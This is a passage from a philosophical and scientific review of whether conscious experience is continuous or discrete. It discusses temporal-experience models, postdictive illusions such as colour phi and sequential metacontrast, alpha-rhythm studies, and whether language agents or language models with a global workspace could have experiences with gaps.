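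Philosophers usually understand the dependence in premise 2 as supervenience, which means that experience cannot differ unless something in the brain differs. This supports the claim that experience can't change between steps, provided that experience at each instant depends only on the brain's state at that instant and this state stays constant between steps. But experience may depend on a stretch of activity. Suppose it depends on the last 100 milliseconds, and the mechanism switches abruptly from state A to state B. State B makes up 30% of that stretch after 30 milliseconds and 31% after 31 milliseconds. The experience could therefore change smoothly for a tenth of a second after a single abrupt step.

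Supervenience allows experience to stop when the mechanism pauses, because the pause is a difference in the brain, but it does not require experience to stop. The claim that experience has gaps therefore needs the further premise that a state is conscious only while the mechanism is active.

Premise 1 is also vague about which mechanism matters. Neurons fire in separate spikes, but few people would conclude that experience comes in millisecond pieces. *Modelling Consciousness within Mental Monism* (2020) cites an analysis in which Tee uses Shannon's information theory to conclude that researchers should ask how fine-grained the discreteness is. If everything in the brain is discrete at some scale, premise 1 is true, but we can learn very little from it about episodes of a tenth of a second.

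### When a brain state occurs and what time it represents

The position of a speedometer's needle at one instant indicates a speed, although speed is a change of place over time. Similarly, a motion detector in the brain can represent movement without anything in its response having to move. It responds when light falls on one spot and then, a moment later, on a neighbouring spot. *Building perception block by block* extends the idea to duration, so that one detector's output could stand for a flash of 40 milliseconds and another's for a flash of 50.

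Suppose a disc crosses a screen in 300 milliseconds. The viewer's brain might take 400 milliseconds to produce a percept, and the percept might last only 50 milliseconds yet represent the whole 300-millisecond movement. A lasting state can also represent an instant, as a photograph kept for years can show the finish of a race. Srinivasan warns that researchers sometimes confuse how long a stimulus must last for people to perceive it with how long the experience lasts.

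### Three models of temporal experience

Philosophers disagree about how an experience of motion or change relates to the time it covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three models.

On the cinematic model, consciousness is a succession of snapshots, none of which contains motion. Philosophers commonly attribute this view to Francis Crick and Christof Koch, and Philippe Chuard has defended a version of it. On the retentional model, which goes back to Edmund Husserl, each experience is also momentary or very brief, but its content covers an interval. The encyclopedia describes each such experience as a phase of immediate experience together with representations of the recent past, called retentions.

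On the extensional model, an experience of motion is itself extended in time. A person experiences each phase together with its neighbours, over a second or so at most, and these overlaps join the phases into a stream. Dainton defends this model against the retentional one in *Some cosmological implications of temporal experience*.

Hoerl, in *Temporal experience and the philosophy of perception*, finds it surprisingly difficult to say exactly what distinguishes the models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Temporal Consciousness*, some defenders of the cinematic and retentional models accept that experiences last for a short time, a position known as atomism. This brings them closer to the extensional model, but extensionalists explain the experience of change by the relations between the briefer experiences that make up a longer one.

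The models also differ in what they imply about a gap of, say, 50 milliseconds while someone watches a ball:

| | One experience of the ball | Effect of a brief gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cinematic | The ball at one position | No snapshot contains the gap |
| Retentional | The ball here, having just been there | The next experience can present the earlier position as leading straight to the present one |
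| Extensional | A stretch of experience during which the ball moves | The stretch lacks a part, so the person must somehow experience the phases on either side together |

None of the models requires gaps, not even the cinematic model, which a diagram in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Temporal Consciousness* depicts as a row of twelve separate lines. Frequent gaps are hardest to reconcile with the extensional model. If consciousness lapsed five times a second, no unbroken stretch of experience could last longer than a fifth of a second, and the experience of a ball crossing a room would have to continue across several lapses.

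### A gap in experience and an experience of a gap

*New methods for oscillation analyses push new theories of discrete cognition* treats discrete processing as hard to reconcile with experience, partly because people do not see still images with blank periods between them. But a lapse in consciousness would not look like a blank period, because seeing a blank, such as a dark screen, is itself an experience. Someone who wakes from a general anaesthetic has no memory of hours of blackness, so she may have to look at a clock to find out how long it lasted.

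The opposite reaction rests on the same assumption. *The Neurobiological Basis of the Conundrum of Self-continuity* (2022) accepts that there are gaps between moments of experience and holds that the brain must fill them. But if nobody experiences the gaps, the brain doesn't need to fill them and only has to avoid representing a pause.

A person could still detect a gap by comparing the experiences on either side of it. A ball thrown at 10 metres a second travels half a metre during a 50-millisecond gap, so a viewer whose experiences contained only positions might notice a jump. If her experiences also represented the ball's speed and direction, the ball would reappear where she expected it. People's failure to notice gaps is therefore only weak evidence against them.

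Some Buddhist writers hold that long meditation practice can make the separate moments of experience perceptible. Srinivasan objects that meditators should then report somewhat choppy experience even when it has no content, but they usually do not. This objection counts more against the claim about meditation than against gaps between moments, because attention cannot reveal a gap if there is nothing in it to attend to. At best, attention could reveal abrupt changes from one moment to the next.

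Evan Thompson, whom Srinivasan quotes, asks what holds together a mind with gaps when, for example, a meditator's attention stays steady for a long time. The Yogacara school of Buddhism proposed a continuous "store consciousness" beneath the changing contents. Srinivasan points out that if this store is unconscious, it explains the continuity of the mind but not of experience. For LIDA, an unconscious store would be enough to answer Thompson's question, because memories persist between broadcasts. It would not explain why experience seems continuous, which may depend on what each experience represents.

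### Does discrete perception violate supervenience?

*In the interest of saving time* (Fekete, Van de Cruys and colleagues, 2018) argues that a discrete theory cannot account for the experience of movement without violating supervenience. It mainly criticizes the theory of Herzog and colleagues, in which the brain first processes a stimulus unconsciously and then produces the complete percept all at once.

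Fekete and colleagues use the example of an illusion called colour phi. A green disc flashes in one place and a red disc in another, and the viewer sees a single disc that moves across and changes colour about halfway. Suppose one brain state produces this whole percept. They see only two possibilities. Either the viewer does not really experience the disc in different places at different times, or her experience changes while the brain state stays the same. The second possibility would violate supervenience.

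They argue that a discrete theory can avoid both only if the brain has a separate state for each position the viewer perceives. With ten positions in a 350-millisecond cycle, the brain would have to switch states about 29 times a second, which they doubt it can do. They used dye recordings from the primary visual cortex of an awake monkey to estimate how the cortex responds to a brief stimulus, then used a linear model to predict its response to a signal that switched repeatedly. The predicted activity moved in clear steps at 2 switches a second but varied smoothly at 20.

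In their 2019 reply, *Building perception block by block*, Adrien Doerig, Frank Scharnowski and Michael Herzog agree that two different percepts require two different brain states. But they count the whole movement as one percept, encoded by one state. A faster movement, or one in another direction, would involve a different state, so supervenience holds and the brain does not need a new state for every position.

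The reply succeeds on this point. Supervenience implies that identical brain states come with identical experiences, but not that an experience of a succession must itself be a succession. Fekete and colleagues partly anticipate this in a footnote. They deny that time has to represent time, but insist that if someone experiences one event before another, the neural events behind the two experiences must occur in that order. Their argument depends on this ordering requirement, not on supervenience. An extensionalist can accept the requirement, but a retentionalist will reject it because a single experience can present one event as earlier than another. If the requirement is rejected, nothing supports the figure of 29 switches a second.

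Doerig and colleagues concede more than they need to, however. They write that the experience of motion only seems to extend in time, and they place themselves close to illusionism, the view that qualia, or felt qualities, only seem to exist as distinct entities. They also suggest that Fekete and colleagues' argument works only for realists about qualia. But a retentionalist can be a realist about the felt quality of seeing something move and still hold that the experience is momentary. So the two sides disagree about whether an experience has to be spread over the time it represents.

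The reply does not answer another of Fekete and colleagues' objections. People usually experience many things at once, and these change at different times. If a viewer is conscious of five things, and each updates four times a second at staggered moments, her total experience changes 20 times a second. A pause in one would leave the other four in place. Fekete and colleagues add that brain activity is less synchronised during alert wakefulness, which suggests that the contents do not all update together. Each content could still update discretely, but gaps in the whole experience would be much less likely. A theory like LIDA can avoid the problem only if a single broadcast contains everything the person experiences at that moment.

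The monkey recordings are weaker evidence. Fekete and colleagues acknowledge that their limits may be wrong if the cortex is highly non-linear, and ignition is highly non-linear. They also argue that a slow transition between two states makes the boundary between them arbitrary. But the voltages in a digital computer also change gradually, and its circuits still count as discrete because they read each voltage only after it has settled.

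### Clocked machines and continuous processes

A digital computer works in steps, which its clock keeps in time, but it can simulate a continuous process to almost any accuracy. Suppose the activity x of some neurons decays according to T dx/dt = −x, where T is 100 milliseconds. A program can replace this curve with steps of length h:

x(t + h) = x(t)(1 − h/T)

If x starts at 1, its exact value after 100 milliseconds is about 0.3679. Steps of 10 milliseconds give 0.3487, steps of 1 millisecond give 0.3660 and steps of 0.1 milliseconds give 0.3677. Fekete and colleagues mention a model of motion perception that can likewise run either continuously or in about 50 steps a second. The model uses input from about 100 milliseconds after an event to determine what happened.

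The computer might take an hour to simulate those 100 milliseconds, and the simulated neurons might represent a movement that lasted 300 milliseconds. If the simulation were conscious, the length of its experience would depend on which of its processes mattered. Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, whatever the system is made of, could ignore the clock because the simulated neurons do the same work at any clock speed. Integrated information theorists would examine the physical chip, but they would use their exclusion rule to select the time grain rather than simply adopt the chip's clock rate.

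A continuous system can also behave discretely. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe human thought as quasi-symbolic and all-or-none, although the brain that produces it is continuous. Inferring continuous experience from a continuous mechanism is therefore no safer than inferring discrete experience from a discrete one.

### Language agents with a workspace

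A computer's clock rate is also distinct from the rate at which a program broadcasts information. A processor with three billion cycles a second could run a workspace that selects new contents once a second or once an hour.

*A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) describes a language agent, a program that stores its observations, beliefs and plans as text and uses a language model to process them. The design starts from the agents that Park and colleagues built for a simulated town called Smallville. Those agents store everything in a single memory, so nothing has to compete for entry to a workspace. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose separate modules for perception, for beliefs, and for desires and plans. A competition function would choose 50 items from the modules, including the ten most salient observations, and only these could enter the workspace.

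They argue that if global workspace theory is correct, this agent would have phenomenal consciousness. On their account, the theory requires modules that work in parallel, competition for entry to a workspace, a workspace that maintains and manipulates what enters, and broadcast back to enough of the modules. They do not require ignition, because they see no reason why coherent action should need that non-linear process.

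None of the four conditions specifies a rate or a duration. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say only that the program calls the competition function "periodically". If they are right about the agent, its designer could adjust one setting to change how often new contents became conscious, without affecting whether the agent was conscious.

Their account also leaves open whether the agent's experience would have gaps. They summarise the theory as holding that a representation is conscious when it is present in the workspace, but when they state their own view, they require the workspace to be manipulating it. Suppose the competition happens every ten seconds and the workspace then processes the winners for two seconds. If presence is enough, the agent's experience could continue without a break and change every ten seconds, but if manipulation is necessary, the agent would be conscious only a fifth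 of the time.

Presence in the workspace alone is hard to accept as sufficient for experience. If someone suspended the program for a week with 50 sentences in its workspace, the agent would have a week of unchanging experience. Requiring the program to manipulate the sentences avoids this result, but then experience lapses whenever processing pauses. Workspace theorists must make the same choice about a face that the brain stores silently after ignition. Baars suggests that a content may have to stay in the workspace for a minimum time, a possibility that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention but set aside. If that minimum were set in seconds rather than processing steps, consciousness would depend on the computer's speed.

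### A workspace inside a language model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports a workspace-like structure that developed in Anthropic's Claude models during training. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each one through a fixed series of layers. Gurnee and colleagues found a small set of representations, mainly in the middle layers, that the model can report and use for flexible reasoning. These representations reach many other processes within a single pass through the layers, without the feedback loops that sustain ignition in the brain. The paper takes no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

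When the evidence is ambiguous, a language model's early layers represent the ambiguity and its later layers quickly settle on one possibility. Dehaene and Naccache regard this as a sign of all-or-none entry to the workspace, though they think ignition has not yet been fully demonstrated. They suggest that layer depth might play the role that time plays in the human workspace, and that generating tokens one after another adds a loop. Because the switch happens across layers, slower hardware would make it take longer without changing the result.

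If the model did have experiences, its architecture would not settle how to divide them. There might be one experience for each pass, or one might continue through many passes. The computation has a boundary at every token, but the larger changes in content come when the topic changes. The workspace typically holds about six coherent ideas in total, and these change abruptly at that point.

Dehaene and Naccache expect any sense of time in such a model to be very different from a person's, because all the earlier tokens are available to it together, however far back they are. The model may also receive the same text whether a user replies after a minute or a year, and it can't represent the gap unless something in its input indicates the date.

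## Long unconscious integration before a percept

The colour phi illusion, which Fekete and colleagues used in their argument about supervenience, also raises a question about timing. *The Logic of Appearance* describes a version in which a red spot appears for 150 milliseconds, the screen stays blank for 50, and a green spot appears nearby for 150. Viewers see a single spot move and turn green about halfway across.

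The midpoint of this movement falls 175 milliseconds after the red spot appears, while the screen is blank. The green spot appears at 200 milliseconds, and nothing before then indicates its colour or position. The brain can therefore construct the movement and colour change only after the green spot has appeared, yet they seem to happen before the spot reaches its final position. If people experienced each moment as soon as its signals arrived, they would see a red spot, a blank and a green spot.

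Colour phi is a postdictive effect, in which a later stimulus changes how a person perceives an earlier one. Keuninckx and Cleeremans (2021), in *The color phi phenomenon*, note that the timing and spacing that produce it vary between viewers, and that people can also see a mixture of the two colours. Kolers and von Grünau (1976) found that colour switched abruptly in the illusion, whereas shape changed gradually along the path. Fekete and colleagues point out that neither discrete nor continuous theories explain this difference.

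Michel (2020) observes that many different postdictive effects span only 100–150 milliseconds. Signals already take 50 or 60 milliseconds to travel from the eye to the visual cortex, so it is plausible that conscious perception follows 150 milliseconds of unconscious processing. The dispute is mainly about effects that last two or three times as long.

### Delay or revision

The simplest explanation of colour phi is that the brain delays interpreting the interval between the red and green spots until it has processed the green one, and the viewer experiences a spot that moves and changes colour only after that delay. Another explanation is that she does experience a red spot, a blank and a green spot, but her brain replaces the memory before she can report it.

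The philosopher Daniel Dennett named these possibilities after two ways of falsifying history. *Reporting dream experience* explains that "Stalinesque" revision stages a false event, like a show trial, whereas "Orwellian" revision rewrites the record afterwards. Dennett doubted that the distinction makes sense within a fraction of a second, because the viewer could not tell the two apart. But if the brain does rewrite the record, the viewer could have experienced events continuously as they happened, and colour phi would not be evidence of a long unconscious period.

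White (2024), in *The perceptual timescape*, proposes a form of revision. On this account, the brain stores up to about a second of recent perceptual information and marks each item with how long ago it happened and its place in the order of events. When the green spot enters the perceived present, the brain adds the movement to this store with an earlier time marker, replacing whatever was there. White deliberately takes no position on whether the stored information is conscious.

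The brain might then replay the movement at its apparent speed, or produce all of it at once. White cites an experiment in which Cowan and Greenspahn (1995) asked people to press a key when the apparent movement between two circles reached either the halfway point or the end. A replay should have made people respond earlier for the halfway point, but responses for both points averaged 338 milliseconds after the second circle appeared. This suggests that the brain produces the whole movement at once, although people may have just reacted to the second circle in both conditions.

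Apparent movement may not require revision. White reports that Keuninckx and Cleeremans suggest the first spot primes nearby motion detectors, so the brain could finish processing the movement before it finishes processing the second spot.

### Herzog's two-stage model

In 2016, Herzog and colleagues proposed a general theory in which conscious perception is delayed and occurs in two stages. In the first stage, detectors analyse a scene unconsciously and almost continuously for up to 400 milliseconds. They code duration and order as features, like colour and orientation, so a briefly flashed green line might receive the labels "green", "oblique" and "50 milliseconds". In the second stage, all the features become conscious together, so the viewer sees the line only after it has left the screen.

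In the model, a percept arises when processing reaches an attractor, a stable state towards which a network's activity moves, like the two stable levels in the equation for ignition. Processing takes longer to settle for difficult scenes than for easy ones, so the model has no fixed frame rate. Herzog and colleagues leave open whether the attractor is itself the conscious state or triggers a signal similar to a workspace broadcast.

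They separate the stages because perception is very precise and, in their view, very late. People can see movement between stimuli only 3 milliseconds apart, which a camera taking a picture every 40 milliseconds would miss. But working out what moved where takes time. In a football match, the players' images keep crossing on the retina, and many arrangements of moving players could have produced the same images. On this theory, the brain uses the unconscious period to find the most plausible interpretation. In colour phi, a single object that changes colour is more plausible than one that vanishes just as another appears.

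The delay need not slow people's actions. Medical Xpress' *Is consciousness continuous or discrete?* (2020) quotes Herzog as saying that an unconscious "zombie" with excellent resolution in space and time drives a person's bicycle. Unconscious control of fast actions is plausible, since some reactions do seem to precede awareness, but it makes the model harder to test because its defenders can attribute any fast response to unconscious processing.

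Fekete and colleagues doubt that whole percepts could settle in this way. A visual percept involves many brain areas, and signals take up to 20 milliseconds to pass between some that are directly connected. During a film, constantly changing input should also keep the early visual areas from settling. If the colour areas left their stable state before the others did, the object might merely look colourless for a moment, in which case the percept would not begin and end as a unit.

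### Magnetic pulses and fused lines

The first evidence for such a long delay came from an experiment that Scharnowski and colleagues published in 2009. They used verniers, which are vertical lines whose lower half is shifted slightly to the left or right of the upper half by a distance called the offset. They showed two verniers with opposite offsets in the same place, one immediately after the other, for 30 milliseconds each. People saw a single line whose offset was a weighted average of the two.

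The researchers also applied a magnetic pulse over the visual cortex at various times. In the letter to *Inference*, White reports that pulses 45–120 milliseconds after the first vernier appeared made the second offset dominate what people saw, while pulses at 145–370 milliseconds made the first dominate. *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli* (Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci, 2026) gives 360 milliseconds as the latest time a pulse had an effect, about 300 milliseconds after both lines had disappeared.

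Herzog and colleagues infer that the fused line cannot become conscious until integration is complete. The result does show that separate information about the two offsets survives that long, since a pulse can still favour either. But people answered afterwards, so the experiment does not rule out that a pulse at 300 milliseconds revised a percept that was already conscious, or changed the information people used to answer.

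### Offsets that cancel over almost half a second

Sequential metacontrast extends this kind of integration over a much longer stimulus. A vertical line appears briefly in the centre of a screen, followed by pairs of lines, each pair further out than the last. Viewers see two streams of lines spreading from the centre and attend to one of them. They cannot see the central line, because the later lines mask it. Yet if it has an offset, the whole stream seems to have the same offset, even though the other lines are straight. If a later line has the opposite offset, the two offsets cancel.

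In *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues first adjusted the size of each offset until a viewer could identify it about 75% of the time on its own. They then combined opposite offsets at different times:

| Times of the offsets after the stream began (ms) | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 and 290 | Merged for everyone, even when viewers tried to report only the earlier offset |
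| 0 and 450 | Merged for about half of the viewers when they tried to report only the earlier offset |
| 0 and 570 | Viewers who knew nothing about the offsets reported the later one |
| 0, 330 and 490 | The offsets at 0 and 330 merged, but viewers could report the one at 490 |
| 50 and 210 | Merged |
| 330 and 490 | Viewers could report either one |

The estimate of 290–450 milliseconds therefore describes differences between people. The last two rows are the most informative. The offsets are 160 milliseconds apart in both, but only the earlier pair merges. A window of constant length that slides smoothly along the stream could not produce this difference, but a boundary at about 450 milliseconds could. The window must also open when the stream begins, because the pair at 330 and 490 milliseconds would have merged if the window had opened with the first offset.

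Three offsets placed after 450 milliseconds merged with one another, even in a version where the stream kept moving outwards. This supports a second window that works like the first. It also suggests that the later lines' greater distance from the centre of the screen does not explain why they did not merge with the earlier ones.

The samples were small, with eight to ten people in each analysis. In the experiment with three offsets, two of the 11 viewers could report the later of two offsets 330 milliseconds apart but did much worse at 490 milliseconds. The researchers excluded them, which was reasonable because the test needed people whose offsets merged at 330 milliseconds and not at 490. However, this also removed the two people whose results were hardest to explain with a fixed boundary.

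A computer model reproduced the findings. It counts an offset in one direction as +1, an offset in the other as −1 and a straight line as 0. A separate memory box for each line processes the offset while the line is visible and then holds the result. After 425 milliseconds, the model adds up the boxes and sends the total to a decision network. Opposite offsets at 0 and 330 milliseconds therefore cancel, as they would at any distance within the window, while an offset at 490 milliseconds counts toward the next total. The researchers built in the window length and set four other parameters by hand, so the fit shows only that a mechanism whose window has a definite start and end can produce the findings.

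### What opens, closes or interrupts a window

Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2024), in *Temporal windows of unconscious processing cannot easily be disrupted*, tried to disrupt the window. A ring that appeared around the stream partway through did not stop opposite offsets from merging. In earlier studies by the same laboratory, offsets still merged when an object hid part of the stream or when the viewer's eyes moved. But removing a few lines from the stream did stop offsets before and after the gap from merging, presumably because the brain no longer treated the stream as one object.

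Vogelsang and colleagues tested whether this gap also started a new window. They put offsets at about 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, with the gap between the first two. If the gap had started a new window, the last two offsets should have merged, but 12 viewers could still report the final one. The researchers conclude that the window stayed open while the brain processed the stream before and after the gap as separate objects.

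This conclusion makes the theory more plausible, since a person who sees two cars should not average their colours. It also makes the window harder to detect, because merging is the usual sign that two offsets share a window, and here they can share one without merging. The experiment does not show that the two parts of the stream became conscious at the same moment.

The same group also found that the window's length depends on how much processing the task requires, and acknowledges that this makes another result harder to interpret. A flash 200 milliseconds before the stream did not affect integration, which might mean that the stream opened its own window. But the flash could also have opened a window that ended before the stream began, or one long enough to include both offsets.

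### The 2026 recordings

Menétrey and colleagues looked for both stages of the model in the brain activity of 18 people. Each stream lasted 271 milliseconds. Some streams had one offset, at about 0, 100 or 200 milliseconds. Others had an offset at 0 and the opposite one at 100 or 200, and the rest had only straight lines. Each person saw 192 streams of each type while 128 scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. After each stream, they pressed a button to report a left or right offset, guessing if necessary.

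With a single offset, people answered correctly about 70% of the time, wherever in the stream the offset appeared. With two opposite offsets, 47% of answers matched the earlier one, which is chance level. The figure for straight streams was similar, at 49%, when the researchers scored answers against a randomly chosen direction.

The researchers then trained statistical classifiers on the recordings. For streams with a single offset, the results were as follows, in milliseconds from the start of the stream:

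| Time of the offset | Classifier detected an offset from | Activity shifted from occipital to parietal at | Classifier separated correct from incorrect answers from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 360 | 480 |
| 100 | 330 | 460 | 460 |
| 200 | 370 | 570 | 570 |

Each offset therefore became detectable about 170–240 milliseconds after it appeared, first in a pattern strongest over the occipital cortex at the back of the head. A classifier trained to detect an offset at 100 milliseconds also detected one at 0 milliseconds, but about 100 milliseconds earlier. The brain tracked when each offset occurred, although viewers saw an offset along the whole stream.

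Opposite offsets left similar traces. The occipital pattern showed whether a stream contained one offset or two and, from 420 milliseconds, when the opposite offset had appeared. Because viewers cannot normally report these details, Menétrey and colleagues regard the pattern as a correlate of unconscious processing.

The later pattern was strongest over central and parietal areas. It helped to distinguish streams with offsets from straight ones, but not streams with one offset from streams with two. It also distinguished correct from incorrect answers. The researchers propose that the shift to this pattern marks the change from encoding separate offsets to forming a single percept.

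Menétrey and colleagues acknowledge limits to this conclusion. People had to answer after every stream, and the study had no condition without reports. The later pattern resembles the P3 wave and could reflect a decision about the stimulus, though not the button press, which came at around 900 milliseconds. A more fundamental limit is that the brain may encode something at a different time from when the person experiences it. Menétrey and colleagues therefore say that neither the shift nor the parietal pattern has to be the event that produces the experience. They also do not distinguish felt experience from access.

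Another weakness of the analysis of answers is that its classifier separated correct answers from incorrect ones rather than "left" from "right", so it may have picked up how clear the offset looked or how confident the person was.

It is also unclear what people saw when the offsets opposed each other. They could have seen a straight line, a faint remaining offset, or one offset on some trials and the other on the rest, and a choice between left and right cannot distinguish these possibilities. The recordings seem to count against a perfectly straight line, since the parietal pattern separated these streams from straight ones. If people saw only one of the two offsets on each trial, the brain was choosing between them rather than averaging them.

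The timing of the shift is harder to reconcile with the window of the 2019 experiments. If a window opens with the stream and closes after a set time, the percept should form at the same moment wherever the offset was. Instead, the shift came later for later offsets, about 360, 360 and 370 milliseconds after the offset itself. One would expect this if each offset went through the same processing stages with its own timing and no common closing time. Menétrey and colleagues suggest that an offset may open a window and that the end of the stream may make it close sooner. But in the 2019 experiments, the window seemed to open with the stream even when the first line was straight.

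### Trouble for theories based on visual areas

If the two-stage interpretation is correct, it is a problem for Lamme's recurrent processing theory. In *A new empirical challenge for local theories of consciousness*, Michel and Doerig use long postdictive effects to argue against theories in which a person is conscious of a feature once sensory areas have represented and processed it adequately. In sequential metacontrast, the visual areas appear to represent each offset and its timing, but viewers cannot report the offsets separately.

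Lamme could reply that viewers briefly experience each offset but lose it before they can access it, which is another form of revision. He could also say that the processing is not yet adequate because local feedback has not bound the offset to the moving line. The recordings do not rule out either reply, because they show that the information was present but not whether viewers experienced it.

### Can a continuous process explain the same effects?

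Fekete and colleagues argue that postdiction requires a delay and a window of integration, but that the window can slide. Doerig and colleagues object that viewers should then see a still disc before and after the movement. This objection applies to a window that passes on its whole contents at every instant. But Fekete and colleagues also cite a smoothing model, which estimates what was happening at one moment from input that arrived before and after it.

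If the estimate runs 100 milliseconds late, then in the colour phi example the estimate for the halfway moment, at 175 milliseconds, is ready at 275. By then the green spot has been on the screen for 75 milliseconds, and the brain may have enough information to infer a moving spot that changes colour. The viewer's experience would be delayed but uninterrupted. The real delay might have to be somewhat longer, because signals take time to reach the cortex.

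A viewer would probably see the spot rest briefly at each end of its path. Doerig and colleagues say that people never see this, but White describes the usual percept as a spot, then movement, then a spot. An experiment that asked viewers how long the spot seemed to rest at each end could help settle this disagreement.

However, a smoothing model with a constant delay cannot explain sequential metacontrast. If the delay is long enough to merge offsets 330 milliseconds apart, it should also merge the offsets at 330 and 490 milliseconds, which are only 160 milliseconds apart. A continuous process would need to change how it integrates over time, for instance by accumulating evidence about a new object and starting again once it had produced a result. Such a process could run without pause, but its results would arrive in steps. Sequential metacontrast is therefore much better evidence for discreteness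 than colour phi.

### One frame or many separate results

In the letter to *Inference*, White applies his 2018 complaint about inconsistent frame durations to Herzog's theory. A later paper, *All in Good Time* (Herzog, Drissi-Daoudi and Doerig, 2020), again argues for two stages, and White notes that it proposes a duration of about 450 milliseconds. That was the longest average for any one person in the 2019 study, and the average across people was about 370. White adds that one kind of visual integration lasts about 3,000 milliseconds, and nobody would propose a conscious frame that long.

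Defenders of discrete perception also disagree about how long a percept takes to form and what it contains. *The Flash-Lag, Fröhlich and Related Motion Illusions Are Natural Consequences of Discrete Sampling in the Visual System* explains several illusions by dividing perception into moments of 100–150 milliseconds, in each of which the viewer registers only a moving object's final position. In Herzog's account, percepts take about three times as long to form and contain the whole movement.

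This variety does not refute the two-stage model, because an attractor can take any length of time to form. Doerig and colleagues themselves say that no experiment has found a single sampling rate that holds across tasks. White's stronger objection is that the results of separate processes enter perception piecemeal. In *The perceptual timescape*, he adds that people can see moving dots before the brain has worked out their overall pattern of movement. Likewise, viewers of sequential metacontrast might see lines moving outwards from the start and perceive the direction of the offset only later.

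In that case, each result could arrive in a single step while the rest of experience continued. Experience can be delayed and still be continuous, just as a live television broadcast is when it reaches viewers five seconds late. Vishne and colleagues note that colour phi is no longer paradoxical if a person perceives nothing at all before the second flash, but a delay in perceiving the spot alone would be enough to explain the illusion. The experiments on long integration therefore support delayed perception, and sequential metacontrast gives some support to stepwise updates of one object's features. These findings do not show that the whole of experience updates at once, or that it stops between updates.

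To decide between Herzog and White, researchers would need to know whether a viewer is conscious of anything else while the offsets are merging. Asking viewers whether the ring that Vogelsang and colleagues flashed around the stream appeared before the stream ended would not settle this. On the two-stage model, the percept includes the order of events, so viewers could answer correctly even if the ring and the stream became conscious at the same instant.

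## Brain rhythms as a possible sampling clock

The updates in sequential metacontrast take roughly 400 milliseconds and seem to start when a stimulus appears. Other supporters of discrete perception look for a faster clock that runs without being triggered by a stimulus. Their usual candidate is the alpha rhythm, a wave of electrical brain activity that repeats 8–13 times a second and is strongest at the back of the head. One cycle lasts about 100 milliseconds, close to the length of Stroud's moments. In the simplest version, each alpha cycle is one perceptual frame, so the brain merges stimuli that arrive in the same cycle and separates those that arrive in different cycles.

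The alpha rhythm runs faster in some people than in others. Researchers can measure a person's individual alpha frequency, the frequency at which this rhythm peaks, from a few minutes of scalp recordings. If each cycle is a frame, people with faster rhythms have shorter frames and should be better at telling apart events that are close together in time.

### Two flashes and one frame

If frames last T milliseconds and two very brief flashes start d milliseconds apart, where d is less than T, the first flash is equally likely to arrive at any point in a frame. The second falls into the same frame only if the first arrives more than d milliseconds before the frame ends, so the probability that they share a frame is 1 − d/T. For flashes 40 milliseconds apart, the probability is 0.60 at 10 cycles a second and 0.52 at 12. Flashes half a cycle apart should merge half the time, and flashes more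 than a full cycle apart should never merge.

The usual test is the two-flash task, in which a person sees one or two flashes in the same place and says how many there were. Coffin and Ganz used it in 1977, but most current research follows *The Speed of Alpha-Band Oscillations Predicts the Temporal Resolution of Visual Perception* (Samaha and Postle, 2015). Samaha and Postle showed people pairs of 40-millisecond flashes with gaps of 10–50 milliseconds. On half the trials they showed a single flash that lasted as long as a pair and its gap, so people could not use the total duration as a clue. Among the 20 people in the analysis, those with faster alpha rhythms needed shorter gaps to tell two flashes from one. The correlation was −0.50 when they measured alpha with the eyes closed and −0.61 when they measured it just before the flashes.

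Samaha and Postle illustrate the frame explanation with a gap of 30 milliseconds. The two flashes and the gap between them last 110 milliseconds, which fits into one cycle of a 9 Hz rhythm but not of an 11.5 Hz rhythm. However, it fits into the slower cycle only if the first flash begins exactly when the cycle does, and the flashes came at varying times. If only the onsets have to share a frame, d is 70 milliseconds, and the formula gives the chance that they do as about 36% for the slower rhythm and 18% for the faster one. The person with the faster rhythm still has an advantage, but even the person with the slower rhythm should usually see two flashes.

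Each person's rhythm also varied from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 Hz, and it was faster before correct answers, but only by a few hundredths of a hertz. If all the measured variation were real variation in a clock, the frame formula would predict a difference of roughly 0.2 Hz. Samaha and Postle suggest that scalp recordings mix signals from the relevant cells with signals from others whose rhythm does not change, which would hide a larger effect. That is possible, but then the recordings cannot confirm that the rhythm sets the length of a frame.

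When the flashes are identical, the answer "one flash" is also ambiguous. The two flashes may have merged, or the person may have missed one because it arrived when her visual cortex was less responsive. Samaha and Postle acknowledge this and propose using two gratings with different orientations. People should see a grid if the gratings merge, and a single orientation if they miss one.

### How strong is the link with alpha frequency?

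Buergers and Noppeney (2022), in *The role of alpha oscillations in temporal binding*, found that alpha frequency predicted neither how well people could tell one flash from two nor which answer they favoured. This held both between people and within each person over time. They tested 20 people over several days, showing them one or two flashes with no sound, one sound or two.

Samaha and Romei, in *Alpha-Band Frequency and Temporal Windows in Perception*, combined 27 experiments, including this one, and estimated the correlation between faster alpha and finer timing at 0.46, with a range of 0.39–0.53. Every experiment's average correlation was in the predicted direction. When they counted all 75 correlations equally, the estimate fell to 0.31, mainly because 27 came from Buergers and Noppeney's single sample. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the differences between people that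 alpha frequency accounts for, about 21% in the main analysis and 9% in the stricter one.

Some selective publication seems likely, since a few experiments reported surprisingly large effects. But Samaha and Romei calculate that it would take 252 unpublished experiments with an average correlation of zero to make the overall effect negligible. They also suggest that the null result may have occurred because the flashes appeared near the average person's blind spot, so some people may in effect have been using only one eye, and because single flashes did not last as long as pairs.

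These criticisms are reasonable, but they apply less well to the null result within individuals. Samaha and Romei concede that Buergers and Noppeney had many trials and were better placed than most to detect a within-person effect. The frame hypothesis depends more on this effect than on the correlation between people, because it implies that a person's frames shorten whenever her own clock speeds up.

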